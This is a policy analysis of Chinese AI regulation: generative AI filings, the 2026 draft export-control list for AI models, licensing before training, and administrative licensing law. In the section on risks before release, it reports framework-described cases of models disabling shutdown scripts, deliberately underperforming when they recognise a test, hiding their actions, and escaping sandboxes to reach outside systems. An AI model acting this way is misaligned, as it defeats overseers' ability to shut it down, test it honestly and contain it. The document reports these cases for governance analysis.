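The campaign had dealt with almost nine times as many products as the 1,586 services and apps on the registers of the CAC and its local offices on 30 June. Many of those products would not have needed their own filing, but the CAC probably would not have put failure to file at the top of the campaign's list if nearly everyone complied. For small developers, filing seems to be a rule that officials enforce in waves rather than a barrier to launching a product. A large company could not skip filing so easily, because officials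 would quickly notice an unfiled chatbot from Alibaba or DeepSeek.

Local offices used both formal and informal tools. The Beijing office took down a batch of apps. The Guangdong office carried out technical patrols and on-site inspections, and also summoned companies. The Zhejiang office told companies to improve their filters and the security of their training data.

The second phase moved from companies' procedures to what people did with AI, such as spreading false news, impersonating others and making violent or sexual material. By 2 September, officials had dealt with more than 2,400 further websites and apps, according to a second CAC statement in Xinhua. If a service refused to correct its faults, officials could warn it, fine it, or have it removed or closed. The statement replaced some characters in the names of its example apps with asterisks, so readers cannot tell which company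 was penalised or which rule it broke.

### What the gate looks for

The filing tests mostly concern a model's outputs and training data. To pass, a provider must show that its model upholds "core socialist values" and does not discriminate or violate other people's rights. The first requirement covers political speech. Article 4 of the Interim Measures forbids content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity.

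Critics regard this as the system's real purpose. In *Digital Rights Report July 2026*, the campaign group Human Rights in China argues that the authorities increasingly build political requirements into the design and operation of AI systems. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (2024), which compared 16 company policies with government rules, found that Chinese companies listed risks such as "subverting state power" and "damaging state interests". It concluded that official pressure to avoid some of these risks amounted to censorship.

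The tests do have some value for broader safety. A company that can make its model refuse 95% of forbidden questions has built filters and training methods that it could also use to block questions about explosives or malware. Some companies already do this. In its July statement, the CAC credited the developer MiniMax with detecting and blocking attempts to use its models to write viruses and phishing software.

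But a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it. A test of dangerous capabilities measures what a model can do for a determined attacker who has got past the filters, or what it might do when acting by itself. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly target content and security harms and do not aim to prevent catastrophes. They recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers of frontier models commit in advance to safety measures that take effect once a model passes a set level of dangerous capability.

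Chinese officials know about these dangers. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national standards committee and the country's computer emergency team updated in September 2025, discusses weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control, but it is not binding. Guidelines issued the same month, also non-binding, sort AI security incidents into ten types and four levels of severity and advise companies on how to prepare for them.

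The capability tests that do take place happen outside the filing system:

- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute attached to the government, tested 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 and rated two as high-risk. One of its concerns was how often an amateur could get a complete piece of attack code.
- DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results.
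- Seventeen companies promised in December 2024 to assess their models for safety before release, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. The promises are voluntary.

Since March 2026, companies have also had to put some AI research through an ethics review. An outside panel must re-examine three kinds of high-risk work, including highly autonomous decision systems for safety-critical settings. This second review is closer to a check on frontier risk than the filing is. But according to Han Kun, a project can skip the outside panel if it has completed a filing that included an ethics review. Depending on how thorough that earlier review was, the filing could replace a more relevant check.

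### Whether the claim holds

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. The company can use the model internally indefinitely without a filing. When it wants to open the service to the public, it tests the model's political answers, fairness and training data. The results may be excellent, but the procedure does not require the company to mention the model's hacking ability.

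CAC officials have no routine way of learning about the danger, but if they did learn of it, they could probably stop the launch. They could ask for more material, leave the filing unanswered or cite the ban in Article 4 on content that endangers national security. During an inspection, they could also require the company to explain its training data and how its algorithms work (Article 19). Their power to delay is in some ways broader than a licensing authority's, because the Measures do not tie it to any listed ground.

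The claim is therefore right about ordinary public chatbots but much weaker for frontier models. The Measures themselves do not treat the filing as a licence. Article 23 requires providers to obtain a permit where a law or administrative regulation requires one, which would be a strange provision if the filing were already the permit.

A comparison with version 1.0 of the Model AI Law shows how much more than the name would change.

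| | Generative AI filing today | Licence in the Model AI Law |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Departmental rules that do not name this filing | A statute |
| Decision | A public entry if the CAC accepts | A decision by a named national authority, with written reasons for a refusal |
| Grounds for refusal | None in the Measures | Failure to meet the listed conditions |
| Time limit | None in the Measures | 55 days at most |
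| Operating without it | Penalties in other laws, or a warning, correction order or suspension | An order to stop and a fine of up to 4% of revenue |
| Research before release | Exempt | Needs a licence if the activity is listed |
| Test of the model itself | Mainly content and data | None in the statute; technical standards could add one |

The legal basis matters most if a company wants to resist. At present, a developer whose filing stalls has no formal refusal to challenge. A written decision would at least identify who refused and on what grounds, though how much this would protect a company in practice depends on the courts and officials.

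A law on this model would, however, loosen control over most of the 1,245 services on the CAC's list. They would probably not be on the negative list, so their providers would file only after launch, or not at all. The CAC would lose its current control over hundreds of chatbots and image generators, while it or a new agency would gain stricter control over a few systems. The CAC therefore has a reason to prefer the existing arrangement, and this may be one of the harder obstacles to passing a law.

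The authority would still depend heavily on the company's own assessment, and officials could still summon managers or make a phone call. Compliance with political content restrictions would remain a condition of entry, since Article 4 of the Interim Measures repeats prohibitions in higher laws.

Someone would also still have to write the tests for dangerous capabilities, which does not require a new law. The standards committee could add questions on hacking, biological weapons and loss of control to the next edition of GB/T 45654, and the CAC could ask for the results in every filing by a large developer. That would give officials the information they now lack about models headed for public release. A statute would still be necessary to require the same tests for models that a developer does not release, or to give the regulator an express power to refuse a model that fails them.

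## Export licences for AI models in 2026

The CAC's filing system controls which AI services reach the Chinese public. In 2026 the commerce and science ministries began building a system to control which models leave the country, and it includes a licence in the full legal sense. The plan started in private meetings with companies, and by October it was a published draft with numerical thresholds for frontier models.

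### The private meetings

Chinese officials met leading technology companies in June and early July to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Reuters reported the talks on 8 July in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), published by The Straits Times. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended. The Ministry of Commerce, which oversees export rules, led the meetings, and officials from the NDRC, the planning agency now pressing for an AI law, also took part. The report relies on three unnamed sources, and neither the agencies nor the companies responded to Reuters.

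Two of the news agency's sources said the participants had discussed limits on both closed and open models. According to one, officials also talked about making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, and about restricting who could fund AI start-ups. The officials had not settled the scope of the limits, which might apply only to future models.

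Chinese officials feared that the United States might use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese software, two of the sources said. In June the US government had ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its most advanced models. Chinese officials also worried about losing their country's own technology. In April the NDRC had ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China. Investigators were also examining whether Manus and others that had moved abroad had broken export control laws.

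At a roundtable in May, some Chinese legal experts had already proposed a strict scheme, with a simple filing for basic open-source tools and security reviews for more advanced technology. They would bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or keep them for domestic use. The Straits Times noted that an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. Later in July, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the commerce ministry was consulting AI and semiconductor companies on possible controls.

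### What the October draft lists

China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export is either banned or restricted, meaning that companies need a licence. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to it (*Announcement No. 48*). Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the same day that 14 of the 40 would be banned and 26 restricted.

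Exporters need a licence for restricted technologies and may not export banned ones. Most of the figures below come from Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an explainer that goes through the annex item by item.

| AI technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Banned |
| Agents built mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work | Banned |
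| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Banned |
| Large models trained on "important data", whatever their size | Licence |
| Large models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, or with at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten | Licence |
| Advanced agents, with thresholds of 20 steps per task, 60 agents working at once and 200 tools | Licence |
| AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities | Licence |
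| Design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, and the technology of clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator cards | Licence |

The two data categories come from the Data Security Law of 2021. Core data bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data is a wider, less sensitive class that regulators identify field by field. Models trained on important data would face restrictions whatever their size, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), a report by The Next Web. A small model trained on such data could therefore need a licence even if a much larger one trained on public text did not. The likely reason is that a model can reproduce parts of its training data, so exporting the model may also export some of that data.

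For other large models, meeting any one of the three tests is enough. The parameter test would already cover some Chinese models, although the ministries named none. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

The top-ten test uses a model's rank on "mainstream public evaluations" at the time of export. Unlike a fixed number, it will keep up with the technology, but developers will find it harder to plan around. A company cannot know months ahead where its model will rank, and companies could argue over which evaluations are mainstream.

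Even so, these criteria are far more precise than those for the Model AI Law's negative list. Officials drafting a domestic licence could borrow figures that two ministries have already released for public comment.

### Which routes abroad need a licence

The spokesperson's test was whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it. The answer depends on how a foreign user gets the model:

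| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Programming interface (API), website, app or online software service | Outside the controls |
| A lightweight version running on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Deployment abroad on the company's own cloud | Covered, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Other local deployment abroad, such as on a customer's servers | Covered |
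| A new open-source release | Covered, with an automatic licence |

A foreign customer who uses a model through an API sends questions and receives answers, but never receives a copy of the model. Reuters suggested in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) that the exemption for API access could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while Beijing gained more oversight of transfers.

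The spokesperson described the exemption only for restricted models, so it isn't clear whether a foreigner could use a banned one through an API. This matters for models trained on core data, because the draft defines that item partly by the model being offered as a service.

Officials grant an automatic licence as a matter of course, mainly so that they know what is being exported. The spokesperson said it would let a company export almost as soon as it reported the export. Automatic licences would also be available when Chinese companies build their own computing centres abroad, have chips made there, do joint research with foreign resources or help write international standards. The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers.

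The ordinary licence would therefore matter most to a company that wanted to supply a closed frontier model for a foreign customer to run on the customer's own machines. The company could avoid that procedure by publishing the model under an automatic licence, after which anyone could download it. A bank in Singapore, for example, would then find it easier to obtain a published Chinese model than one supplied only to the bank.

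This is much milder than the ideas reported in July, and companies may have helped to soften it. According to The Next Web, Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers at the firm Dacheng who took part in the consultations, said officials had changed some of the AI items after a first draft and met many of the companies' concerns. They were speaking to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The first draft is not public, so outsiders cannot check what changes the companies secured.

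### How the licence works

The ministries relied on the Foreign Trade Law, last amended in December 2025, and on the State Council's regulations on technology imports and exports. The spokesperson explained that under Article 20 of the law, the commerce ministry writes, adjusts and publishes the catalogue together with other departments. Either a law or a State Council regulation can create a licence, so Beijing could propose one for frontier models without an AI law.

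The announcement also says that the ministries opened the consultation "with approval", but not who approved it. Such approval would fit the State Council's 2013 rule that the Council itself must approve catalogues of licensed products and activities.

Under the technology trade regulations, an exporter of restricted technology needs approval twice:

1. The exporter applies to the commerce authorities, who review the technology together with the science authorities and must decide within 30 working days. If they approve, they issue a letter of intent. Only then may the exporter hold substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer and sign a contract.
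2. The exporter submits the signed contract. The commerce authorities check that it is genuine and decide within 15 working days whether to grant the licence. The contract takes effect when they issue it.

The two reviews can take 45 working days, or about nine weeks, not counting the negotiations that take place between them. That is a long wait for a developer whose model may lose its lead within months. The procedure is also designed for transactions with a buyer and a contract, which an open-source release doesn't have. Automatic licences for open models may therefore be as much a practical necessity as a favour to the industry.

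Beijing has used this catalogue in an AI dispute before. In August 2020 President Trump signed an order to ban transactions with ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, after 45 days. Three weeks later, on 28 August, the commerce ministry added personalised recommendation technology to the restricted list, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to transfer its recommendation algorithm, a central part of any sale, to an American buyer.

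When Clifford Chance wrote its guide, some AI technology was on the restricted list but none was on the banned one, so the 2026 draft seems to propose the first outright bans on exporting AI technology. Companies may get little time to adjust once the ministries settle the text, because the previous revision, in July 2025, took effect on the day the ministries published it. The Japan External Trade Organization (2025), a government agency, counts that revision as the catalogue's fourth.

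### Registration while the list is a draft

The public comment period closed on 15 November. The ministries had not published a final list when Token Runner last checked on 28 October, and they do not seem to have published one since.

One duty did not wait for the final list. From 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register on a commerce ministry website before they export any technology in the draft. This includes exports that they have begun but not completed. The announcement names three situations that require registration:

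- a transfer of ownership to somebody abroad
- permission for somebody abroad to use technology held in China
- a change that puts the technology's owner under foreign ownership or control

The ministry may add others by notice. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the draft list. They give details of both parties, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the deal's expected value.

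On 22 October the state-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had "successfully completed the registration process and obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Some headlines called this an approval. The next day MiniMax made a narrower statement to the Hong Kong stock exchange, Token Runner reports, saying it had completed registration for the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models. DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Reuters, so Yuyuan Tantian's announcement is the only evidence about its registration.

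Neither company can have received an export licence under the new items, because the list was still a draft and the law did not yet restrict the technologies on it. "Overseas licensing" in MiniMax's statement most naturally means that MiniMax licenses its models to foreign users, which is one of the situations that require registration. It does not mean that the state has licensed MiniMax.

Registration gave the two companies a lawful way to go ahead with new releases while the rules were unsettled. If they publish those models before the final list takes effect, the technology will already be public and, under the draft's terms, outside the controls. Registration did not open foreign markets to the companies. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an Economic Times explainer, points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models.

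The commerce ministry may still treat registration as a form of approval. The announcement sets no grounds for refusing a registration and does not require companies to wait for a reply. Yet Yuyuan Tantian described the companies as having obtained rights by registering, and a cautious developer would be unlikely to publish a model while its registration was pending. The CAC's filing gained its force in much the same way. The ministry probably has a stronger legal basis than the CAC, since it cites Articles 18 and 20 of the Foreign Trade Law as authority for the registration. But using the registration to block exports would conflict with the State Council's ban on licences disguised as registrations.

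The two companies finished registering within six days of the announcement, but they are among China's best-known developers, and a smaller company might wait longer. Yuyuan Tantian publicised their success as proof that companies could carry on as usual, but did not mention how many others had applied.

### Control over transfer

The spokesperson put safety first among the reasons for the AI items. Software that writes and alters malicious code could help attackers disable critical infrastructure, and could endanger humanity's common security if a non-state group obtained it. Controls would help keep AI "under human control". The items on malicious code and finding vulnerabilities fit this explanation, and a ban or careful licensing could keep some dangerous tools from foreign buyers.

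The rest of the design depends on where a model goes and takes little account of what it could do there. A Chinese company may sell a restricted model throughout China without an export licence. The controls also exclude API access, so a criminal abroad could rent the same model. Open release gets the quickest licence, although it is the hardest step for a developer to reverse. The main information companies must register includes the recipient and the price, but no safety test results.

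Chinese commentators were open about the export controls' commercial and strategic purpose. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), analysts and industry experts said regular updates to the controls were necessary to protect national security and prevent the outflow of core technologies. They noted that China used to depend on imported technology and now exports it as well. Foreign policy is also a factor. According to Xinhua, the ministry promised extra support for exports that serve joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted.

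The ministries could use the automatic licence as a safety check by granting it only to models that had passed tests for dangerous capabilities, but nothing in the announcement or the spokesperson's answers suggests that they plan to.

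## Would a licence reach training, or only release?

The CAC's filing requirement and the draft export controls barely cover the months when a laboratory trains a model and uses it internally. If a licence in an AI law also began at release, it would control products but not frontier development. The Model AI Law and the Scholars' Draft differ sharply on whether a licence would reach training.

### One model under four sets of rules

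Suppose a company trains an open-weight model like Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters. ("Open-weight" means the developer publishes the weights but may keep its code and training data private.) For several months only the company's engineers use the model, mainly to write code and run experiments for its successor. Then the company publishes the weights.

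| Rules | Before or during training | Internal use | Publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model AI Law, if the model is on the negative list | Licence needed before research starts | New application if the use changes the risks | Licence must cover it; new application if the new users change the risks |
| Model AI Law, if it is not | Nothing | Nothing | At most a filing afterwards |
| Scholars' Draft (critical AI) | Nothing clearly required | Perhaps a safety report, with no fixed date | Nothing, on a literal reading |
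| Present CAC filing | Nothing | Nothing | A filing for a public chatbot or API, but perhaps not for the download |
| Draft export list | Nothing | Nothing while the model stays in China | Automatic licence; until the list is final, registration |

Only under the first row would the state have a say before training, and only if the regulator had listed such models. Even then, the Model AI Law requires a licence to research, develop or provide listed AI but does not mention using it, so the months of internal use would matter only if they counted as development or changed the model's risks. If the authority added large models to the list halfway through a training run, the company would have no grace period and might have to leave its chips idle for up to 55 days.

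Article 95 of the Scholars' Draft exempts open-source AI from the whole law, but the company may not yet qualify during training and internal use, when the model is not open to anyone. The company could claim the exemption from the start because it plans to publish the model, and later change its mind. If officials rejected the claim, Article 77 would require the company to assess the model regularly and report the results, though it could choose when.

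The present rules cover services that offer content to the public in mainland China. Publishing a model for download may not by itself require a filing, because whoever runs the model produces the content. The ethics review can cover work done before release, but it is not a state licence.

A model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed the export draft's limit of 2 trillion. The commerce ministry might therefore be the first authority to learn of it, but only shortly before publication, after the developer had already used it internally. Kimi K3 would not be covered because it was public before the October draft.

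### What can go wrong before release

Chinese officials have begun to describe dangers that a check at release would miss. The fullest account is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. The committee prepared it under the CAC's guidance and published it on 14 September, according to Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026).

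The preface warns that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency, in which models improve themselves, and that people may be unable to predict or control how fast and in what direction the technology develops. This self-improvement would happen when a company uses one model to build the next, which it can do without releasing either model.

The framework also describes reported cases of models acting against their developers' wishes. Some altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after being told to shut down. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Still others, trying to raise their test scores, broke out of isolated environments and intruded into real outside systems. Such intrusions can harm people outside the laboratory before the model is released. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI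 goes rogue?*, wrote that these escapes had intensified the debate over immediate hazards and existential risks.

Theft is a more ordinary danger. The framework lists flaws in chips and computing networks that could let an attacker steal a model's weights or hijack a training run. If thieves copied an untested model during its months of internal use, the developer could not recall it, just as it could not recall a model it had published.

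The committee's general principles call for prompt action against threats to human survival and for research into shared rules on catastrophic risk. They also make promoting innovation the first priority. The document has separate safety guidelines for research and development, deployment, operation and use, so its safety guidance begins before release.

None of this binds a developer. In CCTV News' *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again* (2026), Wen Yuheng, the law scholar who compared the local AI bills for Outlook, said the framework was not mandatory but gave regulators a yardstick for judging companies. He also said companies that followed it would earn more trust from users. The framework has some force when a company wants the CAC to accept a filing, but a laboratory that is only training a model has no filing for the CAC to judge.

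Two newer sets of standards also cover more than the launch:

- The industry standard YD/T 7173-2026 took effect on 1 November 2026. It covers the whole life of an AI system, and Yicai reported that departments developing or using AI must sort the risks they identify into four grades, from low to severe. It also calls for model audits that independently verify how a system works and what it produces.
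- On 24 November the State Administration for Market Regulation announced that China had led work on 78 international AI standards, including a guide to the risks of generative AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). People's Daily's *China Has Led the Drafting of 78 International AI Standards* (2026) described the guide as filling a gap in standards for managing risk throughout the process.

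The first is only a recommended standard, and its idea of severity fits frontier risk poorly. Yicai's examples are a halt to an organisation's key business, a leak of its critical data, and grave damage to its property or reputation. These are losses to the organisation itself, whereas most of the harm from a model that helped somebody make a pathogen would fall on the public. The international guide addresses deepfakes and model poisoning, and it has no legal force in China unless officials adopt it.

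Voluntary texts can develop into firmer rules over time. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues cite Chinese scholarship on how the country's AI governance moved from "soft law first" towards a mixture of soft and binding rules. But the parts that matter most here can be lost in the process. In February 2024 the standards committee asked model providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons. The tests in the 2025 national standard do not cover these capabilities.

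### The trouble with licensing before training

Officials cannot test a model before it is trained, but they can examine the laboratory's staff, security and plans, which is mostly what the Model AI Law's licensing conditions cover. They could therefore use a licence at this stage to stop a careless laboratory from starting, but not to distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues describe a voluntary framework of July 2025 from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI. Under it, a developer predicts a model's capabilities before building it, tests it before deployment and keeps monitoring it afterwards. "Yellow lines" give early warning and call for more protection and oversight. "Red lines" mark unacceptable risk, and crossing one can lead to limits on further development or on release. One red line is making it easier to acquire and spread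 harmful biological agents.

A statute could use the same sequence. The company would notify the state before a very large training run and test the model before staff used it widely. It would need permission only to go further with a model that had failed a test. This would burden companies less than requiring a full licence before research, but somebody would still have to define a very large run and a failed test.

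### Compute, capability or use

Computing power is the easiest trigger to apply early, because a company must plan its chips and electricity before it trains a large model and can therefore estimate its total compute in advance. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that regulators came to rely on compute because large runs need scarce resources that officials can track, and because "scaling laws" roughly predict how performance improves as developers add compute and data. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. The revoked US order of 2023 used 10²⁶, the figure that now appears in China's export draft.

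A common approximation shows what the number measures:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters active per token × training tokens

Caputo reports that leading models in early 2025 were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the model used all 2.8 trillion of its parameters for every token, training on that much text would take about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, well over the Chinese threshold. But many large models use only a small share of their parameters at a time. If this one used 50 billion, training would take 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the European figure. The export draft would still cover the model because of its total parameter count, so the drafters had good reason to make each test sufficient on its own.

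Training-compute thresholds go out of date because developers find other ways to make models better. Caputo's main example is "reasoning" systems, which gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question, and the thresholds do not count that computation. When Caputo wrote, researchers disagreed over whether larger training runs were reaching their limits, partly for lack of data. The objection holds either way, because a model below the threshold can still improve after training. As chips get cheaper, ordinary models cross a fixed threshold too, and the regulator ends up licensing products it never meant to cover.

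A capability threshold would track the danger more closely than one based on size. A regulator could require permission for any model that lets an amateur break into a power company's network, however small the model is. But the developer can find out whether a model has this ability only after at least some training, and a reassuring test result may be false, since the framework describes cases of models hiding their abilities. The export draft's top-ten test is a rough measure of capability that requires no special testing, but it relies on public evaluations, so it can't cover a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

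Scale of use is the weakest trigger for a licence meant to reach training. The Scholars' Draft includes it among the criteria that make a foundation model critical, and Framework 3.0 would grade AI risks by setting, level of intelligence and scale of use. The number of users is a sensible guide to how many people a biased chatbot could harm. But an internal model has almost no users, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot count them because other people run their own copies.

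Compute and parameter counts are therefore suited to deciding when a developer must notify the regulator, and capability tests to deciding what happens next. Whoever sets the thresholds will have to revise them often, which would take longer if changes needed State Council approval.

### Open models

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot delete their copies or force anyone to install a fix. Users can also train the model further to remove its safeguards. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a report on the governance of open-weight AI, concludes that such models cannot be contained after release. TC260's Framework 3.0 also says that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that nobody can repair all its copies.

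A regulator that finds a fault in a closed service can order the company to suspend it. With an open model, the same order would stop only the company's own service and further downloads from its site. Any effective check must therefore come before publication, but the Scholars' Draft exempts the developer at that stage.

Han Xuzhi's argument about control is not the only one for the exemption. *Open-Source AI* (2025), a Chinese research report, credits open models with lowering the cost of training and using AI and with letting far more people study, adjust and build models. It also acknowledges growing disputes over the risks and over what "open-source AI" means. The definition could matter in our example, because if the exemption required a developer to publish training data and code as well, a company that released only the weights might not qualify.

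Chinese developers promote open-weight models partly because cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify them for defensive work, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Framework 3.0 gives this some support by criticising closed models, whose safety rules outsiders can't easily see or check.

The best-known academic defence is a policy article in *Science* by Zhu and co-authors, some of whom work at DeepSeek and Alibaba. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues summarise it as describing six pillars of Chinese AI regulation, including exemptions for open source, efficient rulings by specialised internet courts, and the gradual, experimental introduction of new rules. Zhu and co-authors argue that this approach has created an "innovation- and openness-friendly institutional environment". They also want a consolidated AI law to make the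 rules clearer and more consistent, which they see as going together with favourable treatment for open models.

That is a good case for exempting most open-source developers, such as students and small firms that could not afford a compliance department. It is much weaker for a company able to train a model with trillions of parameters. DeepSeek and Alibaba have a commercial interest in the exemption, which is a reason to question how far it should extend, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Legislators could limit the exemption to models below a size or capability threshold. Developers of frontier models would then have to show their test results before publishing their models, and small laboratories would be unaffected.

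Framework 3.0 puts more of the burden on users. The CCTV interviewer noted, in a fuller transcript carried by the news site Huaqiao (2026), that it prohibits certain conduct by people who download and use open models. Such rules may deter a company that has a reputation to protect, but they will do little to stop an anonymous criminal who has a copy of the weights. Asked how to balance safety and development, Wen favoured a "dynamic" approach, with stricter measures where the risk is higher.

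### Who could judge an application

A licence before release is only as reliable as the testing behind it. In CCTV News' *What the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. These checks are more basic than testing whether a model would help with biological weapons. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party verification, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. Li did not say how many models the regulators themselves check.

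In *Platform Governance of Foundation Model Safety Risks* (2024), Zhou Hui, who leads the Model AI Law team, treats the companies that run foundation models as best placed to find and reduce the risks, and the state as dependent on them. He also says the companies have too little computing power for testing, struggle to assess risk, and favour their own interests. A licensing authority would face the first two problems itself and have to guard against the third.

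At one byte per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 2.8 terabytes, so an examiner would need 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load it. The examiner would also need people skilled at attacking the model, and the company's permission to handle its most valuable asset. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026) warned in its report on AI safety governance that safety testing was becoming harder.

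China has some expertise to draw on. The academy has tested code-writing models for their use in attacks, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has published its own evaluations of frontier risks. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues suggest that regulators could make developers run the Shanghai tests on every new frontier model and report the results. Their paper cites a Concordia AI survey, which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. Three Chinese companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so by December 2025.

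The small number of frontier developers makes licensing more practical. Thorbecke cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China, and no agency could examine them all closely. Licensing only the few most capable would require perhaps a dozen thorough examinations a year, and the state could probably build a team for that. But if the team could not get an open model until it was published, its findings would come too late to stop the release.

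## Would a statute make state power more predictable?

Even with competent examiners, developers would worry about how officials would use the power to refuse a license. At present, a generative AI filing can stall with no deadline and no stated reason. A statute could change that, but companies and the state mean different things by "predictable."

State power is predictable for a company if the company can foresee what it will be allowed to do, how long a decision will take and what could make it lose its permission. It is predictable for the state if companies obey, even in situations that no rule anticipated. Precise rules help companies, but broad discretion may suit the state better, because a company that doesn't know exactly what is prohibited will usually avoid anything that might be.

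### What a licence would guarantee on paper

The case for a statute rests largely on China's existing Administrative Licensing Law, which would apply to any licence an AI law created and provide procedural rights that the CAC's filing system lacks.

| What a company wants to know | Under a licence | Under an informal instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Which rules apply? | Officials may rely only on published rules (Article 5) | Perhaps only what an official says |
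| Are the papers complete? | Officials must list everything missing at once, within five days, or the application counts as accepted (Article 32) | No procedure |
| When will the answer come? | Within 20 working days, plus 10 if the head of the agency agrees, unless a law or regulation sets another limit (Articles 42 and 82) | No limit |
| Why did officials refuse? | They must give written reasons and explain how to appeal (Article 38) | They need not explain |
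| Can officials change their minds? | Only on stated grounds, in some cases with compensation (Articles 8 and 69) | Yes |
| Who can correct a mistake? | A reviewing authority or a court, with compensation for unlawful harm (Articles 7 and 76) | Perhaps a more senior official |

Article 8 protects a company that has relied on its licence. Officials may withdraw or alter a valid licence only if the public interest requires it and either the law behind the licence or the facts on which they granted it have changed significantly. They must then compensate the company for its losses (the English translation wrongly says "may"). In AI the facts change every few months, so officials could easily invoke the exception, and the duty to pay would be the main restraint on them.

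The time limit is weaker than it looks, because Article 45 does not count the days officials spend on hearings, testing and expert review. Testing would be most of the work of licensing a frontier model. Officials would have to tell the applicant in writing how long testing would take, but the article sets no maximum, so an AI law would need to set one.

If officials miss the deadline, a first-time applicant still has no permission. The officials may face discipline under Article 74 if the applicant met the conditions, but their superiors decide whether to act. Under Article 50, however, a renewal counts as granted if the authority has not decided by the day the licence expires. The Model AI Law sets no different rule for late renewal decisions, so a developer could keep a licence for a dangerous model because an office was slow.

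### Instructions without a text

Chinese regulators have already given AI companies informal instructions. Angela Zhang recounts that by February 2023 regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group not to build ChatGPT into their platforms and to keep users from reaching it through other companies' apps. The CAC published its first draft rules on generative AI two months later.

A company that disagrees with such an instruction has no published text to interpret and no written decision to challenge in court. It may not know whether its competitors received the same call, or whether the instruction still applies a year later.

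Angela Zhang gives another reason to prefer a statute, one that applies even if nobody ever sues under it. Chinese agencies often have different aims and send conflicting signals. To pass a law, they must compromise and win the support of senior leaders, so a law is more credible evidence of policy than one agency's statement. American negotiators in the trade war of 2018 to 2020 pressed China to amend its national laws partly for this reason. An AI statute would likewise show developers what the leadership had agreed on, at least when it passed.

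### Where discretion would survive

The strength of the rights in the Licensing Law depends on the conditions in the law that creates the licence. If an AI law let officials refuse any model that "may endanger national security", they could meet the duty to give reasons by repeating those words, because Article 38 does not specify how detailed the reasons must be. The Model AI Law would also subject some AI to a separate security review with no appeal.

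The negative list is another weak point, because the Model AI Law sets no grace period for additions to it. Article 8 protects only licences already granted, so it would not help a developer whose product needed no licence until officials added it to the list.

The Communist Party stands above the agencies. Angela Zhang writes that officials follow policy shifts closely because their superiors evaluate them, and that the leadership expects courts to follow those shifts too. She cites a saying popular among the country's lawyers that the law settles small cases and politics settles major ones. A decision on whether the country's best model may go on sale would probably be a major case.

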